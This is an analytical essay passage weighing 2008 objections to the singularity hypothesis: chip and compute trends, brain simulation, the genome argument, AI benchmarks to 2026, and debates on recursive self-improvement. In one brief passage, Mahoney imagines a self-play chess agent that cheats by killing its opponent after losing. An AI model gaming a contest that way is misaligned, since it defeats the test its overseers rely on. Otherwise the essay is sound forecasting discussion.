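Even while Moore's law held, it was getting harder to maintain. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad draws on *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), a study by the economist Nicholas Bloom and his co-authors. The study measured research productivity by dividing the yearly growth rate of chip density by the amount of research that went into it. Between 1971 and 2014, the growth rate stayed roughly constant while research productivity fell eighteenfold, so each doubling of density came to need about eighteen times as many researchers. The industry had to double its research effort about every ten years to maintain the same growth rate.

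Bloom and his co-authors estimated the number of researchers by dividing research spending by the wages of skilled workers, so their figures count expensive equipment as extra researchers. They measured output in percentages, which is the right measure for Kurzweil's forecasts because he made them in doublings. Counted in transistors added, however, a researcher achieved far more in 2014 than in 1971. Intel's first microprocessor, from 1971, had 2,300 transistors, so doubling that number meant adding 2,300 more, whereas doubling the number on a large chip of 2014 meant adding billions.

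Jeff Hawkins, the founder of Palm Computing, wrote in the 2008 special report that exponential growth requires "the exponential consumption of resources", and that there are always limits to this. The figures from Bloom and his co-authors confirm the first claim for chips, but they don't show where the limit is. An industry can afford eighteen times as much research if its sales have grown at least as fast, as the chip industry's had for most of those decades.

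By the mid-2010s this seemed to be changing. According to The Economist's *Double, double, toil and trouble*, a factory for the most advanced processors cost around $7 billion, and one consultant thought the price could pass $16 billion by the time the industry made 5-nanometre chips, perhaps in the early 2020s. Intel's revenue in 2015 was only 2% higher than in 2011. The analyst Linley Gwennap concluded that "from an economic standpoint, Moore's law is over."

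Yet 5-nanometre chips went on sale in 2020, although "5 nanometres" is a trade name and no part of such a chip is that small. TSMC in Taiwan made them first, and Intel did not make them. SPIE had described in 2008 how chip companies were giving up their own factories and sending their designs to firms such as TSMC. These firms can spread the cost of a factory over many customers, when one company's sales could not cover it. Lithographers worried most in 2008 about whether extreme ultraviolet light could print 100 silicon wafers an hour. The industry solved that problem, and chip makers began using the light for mass production around 2019. By then only ASML made the machines, whereas more than twenty companies had competed in lithography in the early 1980s.

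### Specialised chips and larger machines

Kurzweil's forecasts depended on computation per dollar. In the Computer History Museum's *Ray Kurzweil Interview* (2009), he said it had grown a billionfold since he was a student in the 1960s and added that "we'll do it again in the next 25 years". The first billionfold gain had taken about forty years. To repeat it by 2034, computation per dollar would have to double every ten months, which would mean a gain of more than a millionfold by 2026.

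Computation per dollar has grown far more slowly than Kurzweil forecast. In *Trends in GPU Price-Performance* (2022), Marius Hobbhahn and Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI, a group that tracks trends in AI, examined 470 graphics processors released between 2006 and 2021. They found that computation per dollar had doubled about every two and a half years. At that pace, it would grow by a factor of about 110 from 2009 to 2026. Chips specialised for AI have gained more, but even a further thirtyfold improvement would leave Kurzweil's forecast several hundred times too high.

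The slowdown encouraged specialised chips. When ordinary processors were doubling in performance every two years, a specialised design was soon out of date, so few companies paid for one. Brooks, who had contributed to the 2008 special report, later declared Moore's law on silicon over after fifty years and expected its end to create "lots of new opportunities" for designers. AI chips are the clearest example. An ordinary processor uses much of its energy fetching and decoding instructions, whereas an AI chip can carry out hundreds of multiplications per instruction. It also works with shorter numbers, of 16, 8 or even 4 bits instead of 32 or 64, which need much smaller circuits. Designers cannot repeat these savings for long, because a 4-bit number has few bits left to remove.

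They did, however, make much of McCabe's claim about cheap machines come true. When he wrote in January 2008, the world's fastest supercomputer, IBM's BlueGene/L, filled a hall at an American weapons laboratory and performed about 480 trillion operations a second. Nvidia's H100, a 2022 chip that sold for tens of thousands of dollars, can perform nearly 1,000 trillion with 16-bit numbers. BlueGene/L used 64-bit numbers, for which the H100 manages 67 trillion at most, so it takes seven or eight of these chips to match the supercomputer. The hardware that McCabe had in mind did become common within two decades, though it remains a separate question whether either machine had the computing power of a brain.

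The evidence contradicts the objection most clearly on the fourth quantity, the total computing power in use, though in 2022 it still seemed to favour the sceptics. In *Some reasons not to expect a growth explosion*, the philosopher Magnus Vinding pointed to the list of the world's 500 fastest supercomputers. The machine in last place had improved exponentially until 2010, and the combined performance of all 500 until about 2013. Both then fell behind the trend. By the time he wrote, all 500 together were slower than the fastest machine alone would have been if the old trend had continued. He knew that the computing power behind the largest AI systems had grown very fast from 2012 to 2018, but he thought this growth had stopped, and he took the AI company DeepMind's $572 million loss in 2018 as a sign that nobody could sustain it.

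Growth in supercomputer performance had not stopped. In *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), Konstantin Pilz and his co-authors compiled data on 500 AI supercomputers from 2019 to 2025. The performance of the leading systems grew by a factor of 2.5 each year, while their power use and hardware cost doubled annually. The largest in March 2025, xAI's Colossus, had 200,000 AI chips, cost about $7 billion and drew 300 megawatts. The public list that Vinding used omits many privately owned AI supercomputers, so it missed much of the growth.

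Most of this growth came from building bigger machines and supplying them with more electricity, rather than from better technology. At 2.5 times a year, performance grew about 98-fold over five years. Power use grew 32-fold in the same time, so each watt did only about three times as much work. Work per watt doubled about every three years, as did work per dollar, which is close to the slower pace of Moore's law in the graphics chips above.

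Money and electricity are therefore the next limits. If the power use of the leading machine kept doubling every year from 300 megawatts in 2025, it would need more than 9,000 megawatts by 2030, the output of nine large nuclear reactors. By about 2036 it would need as much electricity as the whole United States used in 2025. *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024), by Jaime Sevilla and his colleagues at Epoch AI, estimated that a single site could probably obtain between 1,000 and 5,000 megawatts by 2030. Companies could exceed that by spreading the work over several sites, but only if they were willing to pay for them. The physical limits of computation are far higher, so they are unlikely to stop this growth.

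The objection was right about clock speeds and about slower growth in transistor counts and computation per dollar. Critics who concluded that the computing power available for AI would also level off were wrong, because companies made up the difference by spending more. McCabe missed this in his reply because he considered only the chip. Spending can grow faster than technology for a while, but that growth ends when investors or power companies can't keep up. Forecasters who extend the growth of the early 2020s to 2045 assume that both can keep up until then.

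## Whether more computing power yields intelligence

Critics in 2008 argued that faster chips would not bring machine intelligence any closer, because nobody had a program for intelligence to run on them. McCabe wrote in his catalogue that, by some estimates, the best supercomputers of the day already had enough processing power to match a human brain. If those estimates were right, something other than processing power was missing, which would support the critics' argument.

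### The brain's unknown code

John Horgan thought the missing part was an understanding of the brain. *Slipping towards the Singularity* (2008), a post on the discussion site MetaFilter, summarizes his contribution to IEEE Spectrum's special report as arguing that recreating consciousness in a computer is too difficult to do soon. In *The Myth of Mind Control* (2004), Horgan had already described the search for the neural code, the rules that connect electrical pulses in the brain with perceptions, memories and decisions.

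In the 1930s Edgar Adrian found that a sensory neuron fires more often as the stimulus gets stronger, up to about 200 times a second. For decades neuroscientists thought the brain used only this rate code. By 2004 they had also proposed that the gaps between pulses might carry information, or that groups of neurons might signal by firing at the same time. Walter Freeman of Berkeley thought pulses only deliver raw data from the senses, and that the important work happens in electrical and magnetic fields that spread through the cortex. Nobody had proved any of these ideas, and Christof Koch told Horgan it was hard to rule any out. The code also seemed to vary with the animal and its surroundings. Bruce McNaughton, who recorded rats in a maze, found that the firing pattern differed from rat to rat, and changed in the same rat when the maze was in another room.

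Horgan gives the usual estimate of the brain's computing power. With 100 billion cells, thousands of connections (synapses) per cell, and one pulse per synapse per second, the brain would perform at least 10^15 operations a second. If neurons also compute in ways other than sending pulses, the true figure could be far higher. In mid-2008 IBM's Roadrunner became the first supercomputer to perform 10^15 operations a second. It did not become intelligent, because nobody knew what program to give it.

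Horgan's argument also assumes that people must copy or understand a brain before they can build an intelligent machine. Without that premise, ignorance of the neural code stops them from copying a brain, but not from building an intelligent machine some other way. His own article gives a reason to doubt the premise. When cochlear implants appeared in the mid-1980s, many neuroscientists expected them to work poorly because their electrodes stimulate the auditory nerve crudely. Yet some deaf patients could soon talk on the telephone, because their brains had learned to use the strange signals even though no engineer knew the code.

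Gordon Moore had a different doubt. In a 2008 interview quoted in Future Timeline's *Gordon Moore (1929-2023)* (2023), he called himself a sceptic, said a singularity was unlikely "at least for a long time", and admitted he didn't know why he felt that way. He then reasoned that evolution gave humans more than intellect, including fingers they can manipulate, and said he could not see machines closing that gap "even if we get them so they're intellectually more capable than humans". Stanford University's *The Naïveté of "Exponential" Growth*, a student page, attributes to him the view that the brain's complexity makes a singularity unlikely ever to happen, which is a stronger claim than he made in the interview.

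Moore accepted that computers might one day think better than people. Good's argument is about intellectual work, including design, so Moore's doubt affects it only where somebody has to build what the machine designs.

### Simulated brains

McCabe and Sotala expected brain research to supply the program that intelligence requires in addition to computing power. As evidence, McCabe cited a team that had run one second of a simulation "as complex as half a mouse brain" and IBM's Blue Brain project, which aimed to simulate a whole human brain.

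The first example matches work by Dharmendra Modha's group at IBM. In *Towards real-time, mouse-scale cortical simulations*, Modha (2007) reported a model of 8 million neurons with 6,300 synapses each. It ran on 4,096 processors of a BlueGene/L supercomputer and took ten seconds to simulate one second of activity. Modha chose 8 million because he estimated that one hemisphere of a mouse's cortex has that many neurons. But the cortex is only the brain's outer layer, and a whole mouse brain has about 70 million neurons, roughly nine times as many as the model. The model also used simplified formulas for its neurons, and the researchers invented the pattern of connections instead of copying it from a mouse.

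McCabe's example was too cautious if it is read as a prediction that simulations would grow. Modha (2007) described a model on the scale of a rat's cortex, with 55 million neurons, before McCabe posted his catalogue. Modha (2012) reported a simulation of 530 billion neurons and 137 trillion synapses on a machine at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. It had several times as many neurons as a person has, but it took about 26 minutes to simulate each second of activity and showed no sign of human intelligence.

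Henry Markram, a neuroscientist at the Swiss university EPFL, led Blue Brain, which used IBM's computers and modelled each neuron in much more detail than Modha did. He rejected the claims of Modha, whose work was McCabe's other example. Scientific American's *Another Perspective on Massive Brain Simulations* prints an angry letter to IBM in which he calls a later simulation, supposedly on the scale of a cat's brain, a "scam" and refers to Modha's earlier "stupid statement" about the mouse.

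Horgan was just as critical of Markram, who had said in 2009 that his team could build a human brain in ten years. Soon afterwards, in Scientific American's *Artificial brains are imminent...not!*, Horgan pointed out that both men's simulations lacked senses and movement, and that their activity resembled that of a brain that was asleep or having an epileptic seizure. He compared the simulations to the aeroplanes that Melanesian cargo cults built from palm fronds.

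No one had built an artificial human brain by the end of the ten years. A filmmaker who had followed Blue Brain wrote in Scientific American that the plan had perhaps been "a pipe dream all along". The neuroscientist Sebastian Seung had asked the filmmaker how he would know whether the simulated activity was right or wrong if it had looked different. Answering that requires a theory of what the tissue does, or measurements to compare with the model, so a faster computer isn't enough.

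By 2025 the simulations were far more realistic. According to GeekWire, researchers in Japan and at the Allen Institute in Seattle simulated an entire mouse cortex on the supercomputer Fugaku. They divided each of nearly 10 million neurons into hundreds of parts, and Fugaku took at most 32 seconds to simulate one second of activity. The model still can't rewire its own connections, as a brain does when it learns. Anton Arkhipov of the Allen Institute said that the same computer could run a model of a monkey's brain, but that a realistic model would need far more experimental data. Horgan was right that limited knowledge of the brain would hold back brain simulation more than hardware would.

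### Simulated evolution

McCabe also argued that, because nobody designed the human mind, a computer powerful enough to simulate evolution might produce an artificial mind without anyone knowing how it worked.

In *The Singularity, AI and IEEE*, a response to IEEE Spectrum's report, the physicist Steve Hsu (2008) complained that most estimates cover the computing needed to run a brain but leave out what it takes to evolve one. He followed the computer scientist Eric Baum, who held that evolution had compressed a vast amount of information about the world into genes and brains. AI researchers would somehow have to repeat that work.

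A computer that can run one human brain at normal speed would need 20 billion years to repeat the brain activity of a population of 10,000 early humans over two million years. If computers doubled in speed every two years, it would take nearly seventy years to bring this down to about one year. This rough estimate leaves out the world those brains had to live in and everything before the first humans. Hsu considered the part before humans harder, since a monkey already has far better vision than any program of 2008.

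A programmer could take shortcuts, such as selecting directly for intelligence, which nature never did. But McCabe did not estimate how much time these shortcuts would save. Even Kurzweil rejected the evolutionary route. In *One Half an Argument*, an earlier reply to the computer scientist Jaron Lanier published by Edge, he agreed that a huge evolutionary program would get stuck at solutions that no small change could improve. He did not believe that hardware was enough, and he expected the program for intelligence to come from studying the brain, about ten years after the hardware was ready.

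### The argument from the genome

If engineers must understand the brain, its complexity matters. In *Is there a model for RSI?*, posted to the SL4 mailing list in June 2008, Matt Mahoney (2008) listed a reason to think the design is manageable among the arguments for recursive self-improvement. Human genes contain only about 10^7 bits of information, he wrote, yet they produce a brain that can learn 10^9 bits and stores them in 10^15 synapses. He concluded that people are not too limited to understand their own code.

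Ten million bits is 1.25 megabytes, about as much as a long novel in plain text. Kurzweil's figure in the reply to Lanier, after removing repetitions from the genome, was 23 million bytes, about 18 times as much. Both figures are tiny compared with the information needed to describe the brain's wiring. Even at one bit per synapse, a full wiring list would be 100 million times as long as Mahoney's figure for the genome.

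Genes start the brain's growth without specifying every detail. Much of the early wiring is random, and experience then adjusts it. An engineer could likewise specify a system that learns and leave the details to it. The algorithmic complexity of an object is the length of the shortest program that produces it. By this measure, the genome limits how complex the design of a newborn's brain can be.

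That limit holds only if the machinery that reads the genes is left out of the count. DNA does nothing without a living cell, and it does not encode the chemistry that folds proteins and guides growing nerves. Anyone simulating development from the genome would have to supply both the cell and the chemistry. When Kurzweil spoke about reverse engineering the brain at the Singularity Summit in 2010, the biologist PZ Myers attacked him, and *Kurzweil vs Myer on Brain Complexity* (2010) discusses their quarrel over how complex the brain is.

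Mahoney's premise also doesn't fully support his conclusion, because a short program may be very hard to understand and even harder to find. There are 2^10,000,000 different strings of ten million bits, and evolution took billions of years to reach one that builds a human. His figures are evidence that a compact design for a learning machine exists, but they don't provide a way to find it.

### Slow progress and missing surveys

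McCabe's catalogue also lists the objection that progress on much easier problems, such as chess programs and self-driving cars, had been "notoriously slow". He replied that most successful AI software isn't called AI, and that companies use it more than consumers do. Banks were using machine learning to detect card fraud, and email providers were using it to catch spam. But these examples don't show how fast AI was progressing. McCabe admitted that only an industry-wide survey could measure that, and that as far as he knew nobody had done one.

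Paul Allen, the co-founder of Microsoft, argued in a 2011 article that slow progress in software and in understanding the brain would delay the singularity even if hardware kept improving. In *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near*, AI Impacts found too little support in Allen's article to judge his claims, and called for comparable measures of progress in brain science and AI.

For chess, good records do exist. Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, collected results from 1957 to 2019 and found that programs had gained an average of 37.6 Elo points a year. A player rated d points above an opponent can expect this share of the points:

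E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A chess program that gains 37.6 rating points in a year would score about 55% against the previous year's program. That is slow progress, as the critics said, but it continued for six decades. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. By 2021 the best program's rating was 665 points above the highest any human had reached, so the human would score about two points in a hundred games against it. The comparison is rough because the later ratings come from games between computers.

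Self-driving cars took longer than many of their makers promised. Almost three months before McCabe's post, six self-driving cars completed a 60-mile course through a mock town in a contest run by DARPA, the American military's research agency. Waymo opened a driverless taxi service to the public in part of the Phoenix area in 2020. Slow progress up to 2008 was therefore a fair reason to expect delay but not failure.

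### What worked

The leading AI systems in 2026 learn from large data sets and did not come from simulating a brain or evolution. The basic idea is old. Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That's OK* (2025) describes the perceptron, an early neural network that the US Navy unveiled in 1958 and the New York Times called an electronic "brain" that teaches itself.

An artificial neural network is a long formula containing many adjustable numbers called weights, which usually start out random. To train one to recognise photographs, a computer runs a picture through the formula and compares the output with the correct label. It then calculates, for every weight, whether raising or lowering it would reduce the error, and changes them all slightly. This single calculation gives a useful direction for millions of weights at once and takes only a few times as much computation as running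 the network, whereas simulated evolution tries random changes and keeps those that help. Learning this way therefore takes far less computation than the route McCabe proposed.

Researchers knew this method in the 1980s, but it became dominant only after 2012. That year a team at the University of Toronto trained a network on 1.2 million labelled photographs, using two graphics cards made for video games. In an international contest, the network's five best guesses missed the right answer for about 15% of the pictures, compared with 26% for the next best team. Companies later applied the same kind of training to text, with networks that learn to predict the next word or part of a word. OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, had 175 billion weights and trained on about 300 billion words or parts of words.

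This history counts against the strong form of the objection. A usable method had existed for about 25 years, but it needed far more computing power and data to work well. Researchers also improved the method itself, so hardware was only one of several obstacles. They did not have to decode the brain first. The neuroscientist Thomas Naselaris told Quanta Magazine that AI was a process "of discovering new routes to intelligence" and not of re-creating human biology. McCabe was right that people might build a mind-like system without understanding how a mind works, although he expected evolution to produce it.

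GPT-3 also supports part of Mahoney's argument. The design and training procedure of such a network fit in a few thousand lines of code, while the trained weights fill hundreds of gigabytes. But even people who understand every line can't explain how the trained network reaches most of its answers.

Hsu also rightly observed that his children learned fast because evolution had prepared them to recognise faces and pick up language. Artificial networks lack that preparation, so their makers compensate with more data. GPT-3 was trained on more than a thousand times as many words as the roughly 100 million a child hears by the early teens.

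### What ten times the computing buys

The returns on all this computing are open to measurement. Thompson and colleagues compared computing power with performance in five fields.

| Field | Gain from ten times the computing | Share of variation that computing accounts for |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | 242 Elo points | 88% |
| Go | 246 Elo points | 49% |
| Temperature forecasts, three days ahead | error smaller by 0.33°F | 94% |
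| Protein folding | 6.7 points out of 100 | 87% |
| Oil exploration (BP) | 43 percentage points more successful wells | 85% |

In every field, raising the score by a fixed amount required multiplying the computing power. Chess shows why. If each player has ten possible moves, looking four moves ahead means examining 10^4 positions, and looking six ahead means examining 10^6. Each further move takes ten times as much work.

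Some of these figures are weaker than others. The protein result rests on five systems, because hardly any of about 200 publications gave enough information about computing. The oil result comes from one company, after the researchers excluded three others for poor or scarce data. That company's share of successful wells also can't keep rising for long, since it can't exceed 100%.

The percentages also overstate the effect of hardware, because software improved in the same years and a statistical fit can't easily separate the two. Thompson and colleagues cite a test which found that a modern chess program could have played at Kasparov's level on an ordinary 1994 computer, years before Deep Blue did so with far more computing power. To support the claim that more computing power causes better results, they point to experiments in the fields they studied. Weather forecasters, for example, run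 a model for two hours instead of one and check whether the forecast improves.

Thorstad counts these results among his reasons to doubt that machine intelligence will grow very fast. They do contradict the expectation that a machine with a thousand times the computing power would be a thousand times as intelligent. If the price of computing falls more slowly, as it has for most chips, each further gain also costs more.

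A constant gain in Elo score can still have large effects, partly because Elo points measure the logarithm of the odds. A gain of 242 points multiplies a player's odds by four. A hundred times the computing power multiplies them by sixteen, so a player who was evenly matched before would now take 94% of the points.

Another reason is that many uses require a minimum level of performance. In 1997 the astrophysicist Piet Hut thought it might take a hundred years or more for a computer to beat people at Go. Programs kept gaining about 84 rating points a year on average, and in 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in history. AlphaGo used roughly 7,500 times as much computing power as Deep Blue. A gain of a few hundred points had made little practical difference while programs were losing to amateurs, but it decided the match once they were close to the champion's level.

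### Capability in 2026

Measurements of AI are much better than they were when McCabe wrote. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures the length of the tasks that a system completes half the time, based on how long they take a skilled person. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026) put this at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. For Claude Mythos Preview, which METR tested in March 2026, it was at least 16 hours. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable because its set contains too few tasks that long. A system that fails half the time needs someone to check its work, and the tasks are mostly in software, where success is easier to test than in most jobs.

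FrontierMath is a set of difficult mathematics problems from Epoch AI. On its hardest tier, the best system solved about 5% in July 2025. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached 97.6% in September 2026. The two scores are not strictly comparable, because Epoch had meanwhile corrected errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems and cut the hardest tier from 50 problems to 43. The test also has almost no room left to measure further progress. Its problems have known answers, whereas a working mathematician must also decide which questions are worth asking.

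The ARC Prize Foundation tests systems on unfamiliar interactive puzzles, all of which people can solve. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), it reports that the model scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard software and 99.9% with software that used OpenAI's own features for managing what information the model has available as it works. Neither score would have been possible with the hardware of 2008, but hardware doesn't account for all of the progress, since changing the software raised the score.

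## Whether self-improvement must run into a limit

Even if someone builds a machine as capable as a human designer, Good's argument needs that machine to design a better one, which must then do the same. Some critics in 2008 thought this process would soon stop, or could not start at all. Matt Mahoney, a programmer known for his work on data compression, put the case most precisely. On 15 June 2008 he asked the members of SL4 whether anyone had a working model of recursive self-improvement, and gave four arguments against the idea:

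- A program cannot output a program of greater algorithmic complexity.
- An agent that could reliably make or test a more intelligent agent would already be that intelligent.
- Nobody knows how to test for IQs above 200.
- As far as he knew, the only existing models of self-improvement relied on evolution.

Mahoney wanted to see a simulated world in which agents of less than human intelligence made themselves more intelligent until they reached the limits of the computer. The agents could not use outside information on how to improve, or random changes followed by selection unless they chose the test themselves. If nobody could build even this, he asked, why believe that people were about to do it with their own minds?

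### Whether a program can write a more complex one

If program P writes program Q, then running P is one way to produce Q. Q's algorithmic complexity (the length of the shortest program that produces it) can therefore exceed P's only by the length of the instruction to run P and print the result. In symbols, K(Q) ≤ K(P) + c, where c is a small constant. Mahoney's version of this inequality left out the constant.

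Peter de Blanc, another member of the list, showed that this makes the strict claim false:

1. Build a machine that copies itself and adds one to a model number stored in the copy's memory. Every copy does the same.
2. No two machines in the line have the same number, so the line contains infinitely many different machines.
3. Let the complexity of machine 1 be K bits. There are fewer than 2^(K+1) programs of K bits or less, so only finitely many machines have a complexity of K or less.
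4. The line must therefore contain machines with a complexity above K. Call the first of them machine N.
5. Machine N − 1 has a complexity of K or less, yet it outputs machine N, which has more.

McCabe (2008) quoted the proof in a reply to the list and called it correct but beside the point. The increase in complexity is tiny. "Machine 1 after n − 1 copies" fully describes machine n, and it takes K bits plus about log₂ n bits to write down n. That adds about 20 bits after a million generations and 30 after a billion. At this rate, adding the ten million bits that Mahoney counted in human genes would take about 2^10,000,000 generations. The machines also don't get smarter, since each one only copies itself and counts.

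The same reasoning applies to any series of programs that rewrite themselves without input, because "run the first program for n generations" always describes the result. Mahoney later proved a version of this. Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, reports the proof and infers that such programs could gain very little knowledge in practice.

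McCabe thought this hardly matters for AI, for two reasons. First, a billion PCs can do far more work than one but are barely more complex, because a short program can specify a billion copies. Second, the limit depends on a program's input as well as the program itself, and any machine in the real world takes in a huge amount of information.

DeepMind's AlphaZero, a later chess program, supports the first reason. In 2017 it started with random weights and the rules of chess, and learned by playing against itself. Within about four hours it played better than Stockfish, then one of the strongest chess programs. In principle, the training program and the starting value for its random numbers are enough to reproduce the trained weights. By the definition above, the trained program is hardly more complex than the untrained one, so a limit on complexity does not limit how well a program can play.

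### Checking an answer and finding one

Mahoney claims that an agent that creates a smarter one must already be that smart. This is true if an agent's ability includes everything it could do with unlimited time, since that includes whatever its descendants achieve. Yampolskiy gives this argument as a proof by contradiction. Suppose a program cannot solve a problem, but rewrites itself into one that can. The rewriting was part of the solution, so the original program could solve the problem after all.

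This reasoning ignores time, and would imply that a newborn baby can already do calculus. A singularity depends on how much a machine can do in an hour or a year, and checking an answer often takes far less time than finding one. In 2020 a team split a 250-digit number into its two prime factors, using as much computing as one processor core would do in about 2,700 years. A laptop can multiply the two primes and confirm the answer in less than a millisecond. An agent could likewise make many altered copies of itself, test them all and keep the best, without knowing beforehand which change would help. In *What would be the simplest system capable of recursive self improvement*, a message to another mailing list, Mahoney himself argued that self-improvement must be experimental, because an agent cannot predict a system more complex than itself.

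In a follow-up on the SL4 mailing list, Mahoney (2008) doubted that experiments in self-improvement would get far. He imagined an agent that plays chess against a randomly altered copy of itself, with the loser dying. After many rounds the survivor should play very well. But the copy might cheat, for example by killing its opponent after losing its queen, and once the agents had solved chess they could not improve further. Factoring larger and larger numbers would avoid that limit. However, people believe factoring is hard only because many have tried and failed to find a fast method, so an agent that found one would show only that it was slightly more intelligent than they were.

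That conclusion is too pessimistic, because an agent that has beaten everyone else can still improve by playing against itself, as AlphaZero did.

Mahoney's last proposal was for parent and child to set each other problems whose solutions are easy to check, and again to play to the death. He expected this to fail because random changes usually make the child worse, and the contest would not detect intelligence well enough to offset that. Suppose that one change in 1,000 helps, and that the contest passes every better child but also 1% of the worse ones. About ten worse children then survive for each better one. If a child has to pass three independent contests, only one in a million of the worse children survives, and the better survivors outnumber the worse by about a thousand to one. An unreliable test therefore makes self-improvement require more testing, but does not rule it out.

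Andrew Zhao and his colleagues have since built something similar. In *Absolute Zero* (2025), a language model invented programming problems and tried to solve them, while a computer ran the code to check the answers. The model got better at mathematics and programming without any problems written by people, although it had first learned from human text.

The argument about IQs above 200 is mostly about how IQ tests work. IQ scores rank people against one another on a scale with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. Only about one person in 80 billion would score 200, so there is nobody to calibrate the test on at that level. Chess ratings don't have this problem, because programs that no human can beat can still play one another. Whether a single number can describe intelligence in general is a separate question.

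Members of the list had suggested winning an election or making a hit film as tests of superhuman intelligence. Mahoney objected that voters and film-goers judge these tests, and that a large group is collectively more intelligent than any individual. He asked how anyone could test for more intelligence than all of humanity has. This is a good objection to tests that depend on human judgement, but it does not apply to a proof that a computer can check line by line.

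### The search for a working model

Stuart Armstrong, a mathematician who later worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, offered a toy model in which artificially crippled agents improve themselves. He admitted that it was crude and left open whether agents at or above the human level could do the same. Mahoney replied that the agents would have to decide for themselves whether their offspring still had the handicap, and that they could never become more intelligent than they had been before someone crippled them. The second point is decisive because the designer had to build the better agent first. The model therefore showed only that a program can repair itself, which was not in dispute.

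In September Mahoney announced a self-improving program, which he called "rather trivial", and a draft paper with a formal definition of recursive self-improvement. According to Yampolskiy, a program has a goal under this definition if its results keep getting better the longer it runs. It is recursively self-improving if it writes a successor that does better at the same goal, which writes a better one in turn, without end. This is easy to satisfy. For example, if the goal is to print a large number, program i can print i times the number of steps it may run, then write program i + 1. Each program does better than the one before, but none is useful. Mahoney's demand for a model had therefore been too weak in one respect, because it didn't require the agents to improve at anything worthwhile.

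A member called Denis objected that a program which rewrites itself is an illusion. Computers keep programs and data in the same memory, so a fixed program that changes its data can do anything that a program changing its own instructions can. Mahoney agreed, and admitted that his definition did not distinguish self-improvement from an ordinary program with a goal. He then proposed instead that a self-improving system may use only the information it had at the start, which excludes machine learning, education, evolution and economic development.

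Mahoney thought the computer-aided design of faster computers might still qualify. But chip designers constantly measure what their factories produce, and those measurements are new information from outside. Denis (2008) answered in *Re: A model of RSI* that a method for solving every possible problem is too slow to be useful. He thought the way to speed it up was to add knowledge about the problems that really occur, which are far fewer than the ones that are mathematically possible. An engineer would do the same, and Good's machine could acquire new equipment, so it was never cut off from the world either. Mahoney's rule therefore defines something much harder than an intelligence explosion requires.

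*A Formulation of Recursive Self-Improvement and Its Possible Efficiency* (2018) defines one restricted class of self-improving systems with a real task and simulates a simplified version. The running time grew only as the logarithm of the number of possible programs, so searching a billion programs would take about three times as long as searching a thousand.

### The bootstrap fallacy

AI researchers had tried to build self-improving programs long before Mahoney asked for one. *Self-improving AI* (Hall, 2007) describes a common view in the field that a machine cannot improve itself without limit, and that believing otherwise is the "bootstrap fallacy". The view rested on fifty years of experience with learning programs that improved at first and then stopped improving. The usual examples were AM and Eurisko, which Douglas Lenat wrote in the 1970s and early 1980s.

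Sotala uses Eurisko as evidence for the other side. Lenat gave it hundreds of pages of rules for Traveller, a science fiction war game. The program simulated battles between fleets of its own design and used the results to revise its rules of thumb, with Lenat's help. Its fleet won a tournament. The organizers changed the rules shortly before the next one, and Eurisko won again. Lenat said the original program could not have designed a new fleet in so short a time, so it had become better at designing fleets. But Hall is also right that Eurisko later stalled, and its improvement over two tournaments is poor evidence that a program could keep improving forever.

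Hall thought the sceptics had generalized from programs and brains that were too limited. He suggested that a mind above some threshold of ability can go on learning without limit. Chimpanzees learn, but they will never build a machine as intelligent as a chimpanzee. Individual scientists have limits too, but Hall saw no upper bound on what scientists can learn as a community. He argued that if engineers can build one machine with human intelligence, they can build a community of such machines that works as scientists do.

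Hall's argument is the best of the period for open-ended improvement, but it depends on a few centuries of science, which cannot rule out a later limit. Scientists also learn from experiments, so their success is weak evidence about a program cut off from the outside world. Hall was cautious in his own conclusion, expecting the first human-level AIs to be secretaries and truck drivers. He thought unlimited feedback would not be possible until there was a community of machines at the level of research scientists.

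### How far away the physical limits are

Sotala's list begins with a broader objection, "There are limits to everything." He replies that the idea requires only minds smarter than human ones, not infinite growth. This is correct but incomplete, because Good predicted that machines would leave human intelligence far behind. If the best possible designer were only slightly better than the best human one, there could be smarter-than-human minds without an intelligence explosion. The reply therefore works only if the limit is well above the human level, and Sotala did not estimate that limit.

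Physics offers two useful figures. In 1961 Rolf Landauer of IBM showed that erasing one bit of information releases at least this much energy as heat:

E = kT ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant and T the absolute temperature. At room temperature, E is about 2.9 × 10^−21 joules. Nvidia's H100 chip uses up to 700 watts to perform nearly 10^15 operations a second, or about 7 × 10^−13 joules per operation. If one operation erases 1,000 bits, which is a rough guess, the chip uses about 240,000 times Landauer's minimum. The leading AI supercomputers have doubled their performance per watt about every three years. At that pace, chips would reach the minimum in a little over fifty years. Engineers could use less energy than that only with circuits that avoid erasing information, because Landauer's limit does not apply to steps that a computer can reverse.

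The other figure is much higher. In *Ultimate physical limits to computation* (2000), Seth Lloyd of MIT calculated how fast a one-kilogram computer could run. Quantum mechanics limits a system with energy E to 2E/πħ operations a second, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant. If all the mass becomes usable energy, the limit is about 5.4 × 10^50 operations a second. That is more than 10^35 times the 10^15 that Horgan gave for a human brain. Lloyd's computer would be hotter than 500 million degrees, so nobody expects to build one.

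The brain also falls well short of what physics allows. It runs on about 20 watts, has to fit through the birth canal, and sends signals along its nerves at no more than about 100 metres a second, while signals in electronic circuits travel over a million times faster. Evolution, working under these restrictions, is very unlikely to have produced the best possible designer.

These figures concern computation, however, and intelligence might reach a limit sooner. Yampolskiy thinks software may be the greater obstacle. Once a program plays a game such as checkers perfectly, more intelligence can't improve its results, and some mathematical problems have no general solution for any program. Marcus Hutter also considers whether intelligence has an upper bound in *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012). On the measure he developed with Shane Legg, an ideal agent called AIXI has the highest possible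 score, but it would need unlimited computing power. Yampolskiy concludes that the limits are probably very far off, and that a process that reached them would still look to us as if it had produced superintelligence.

### Endless improvements with a finite total

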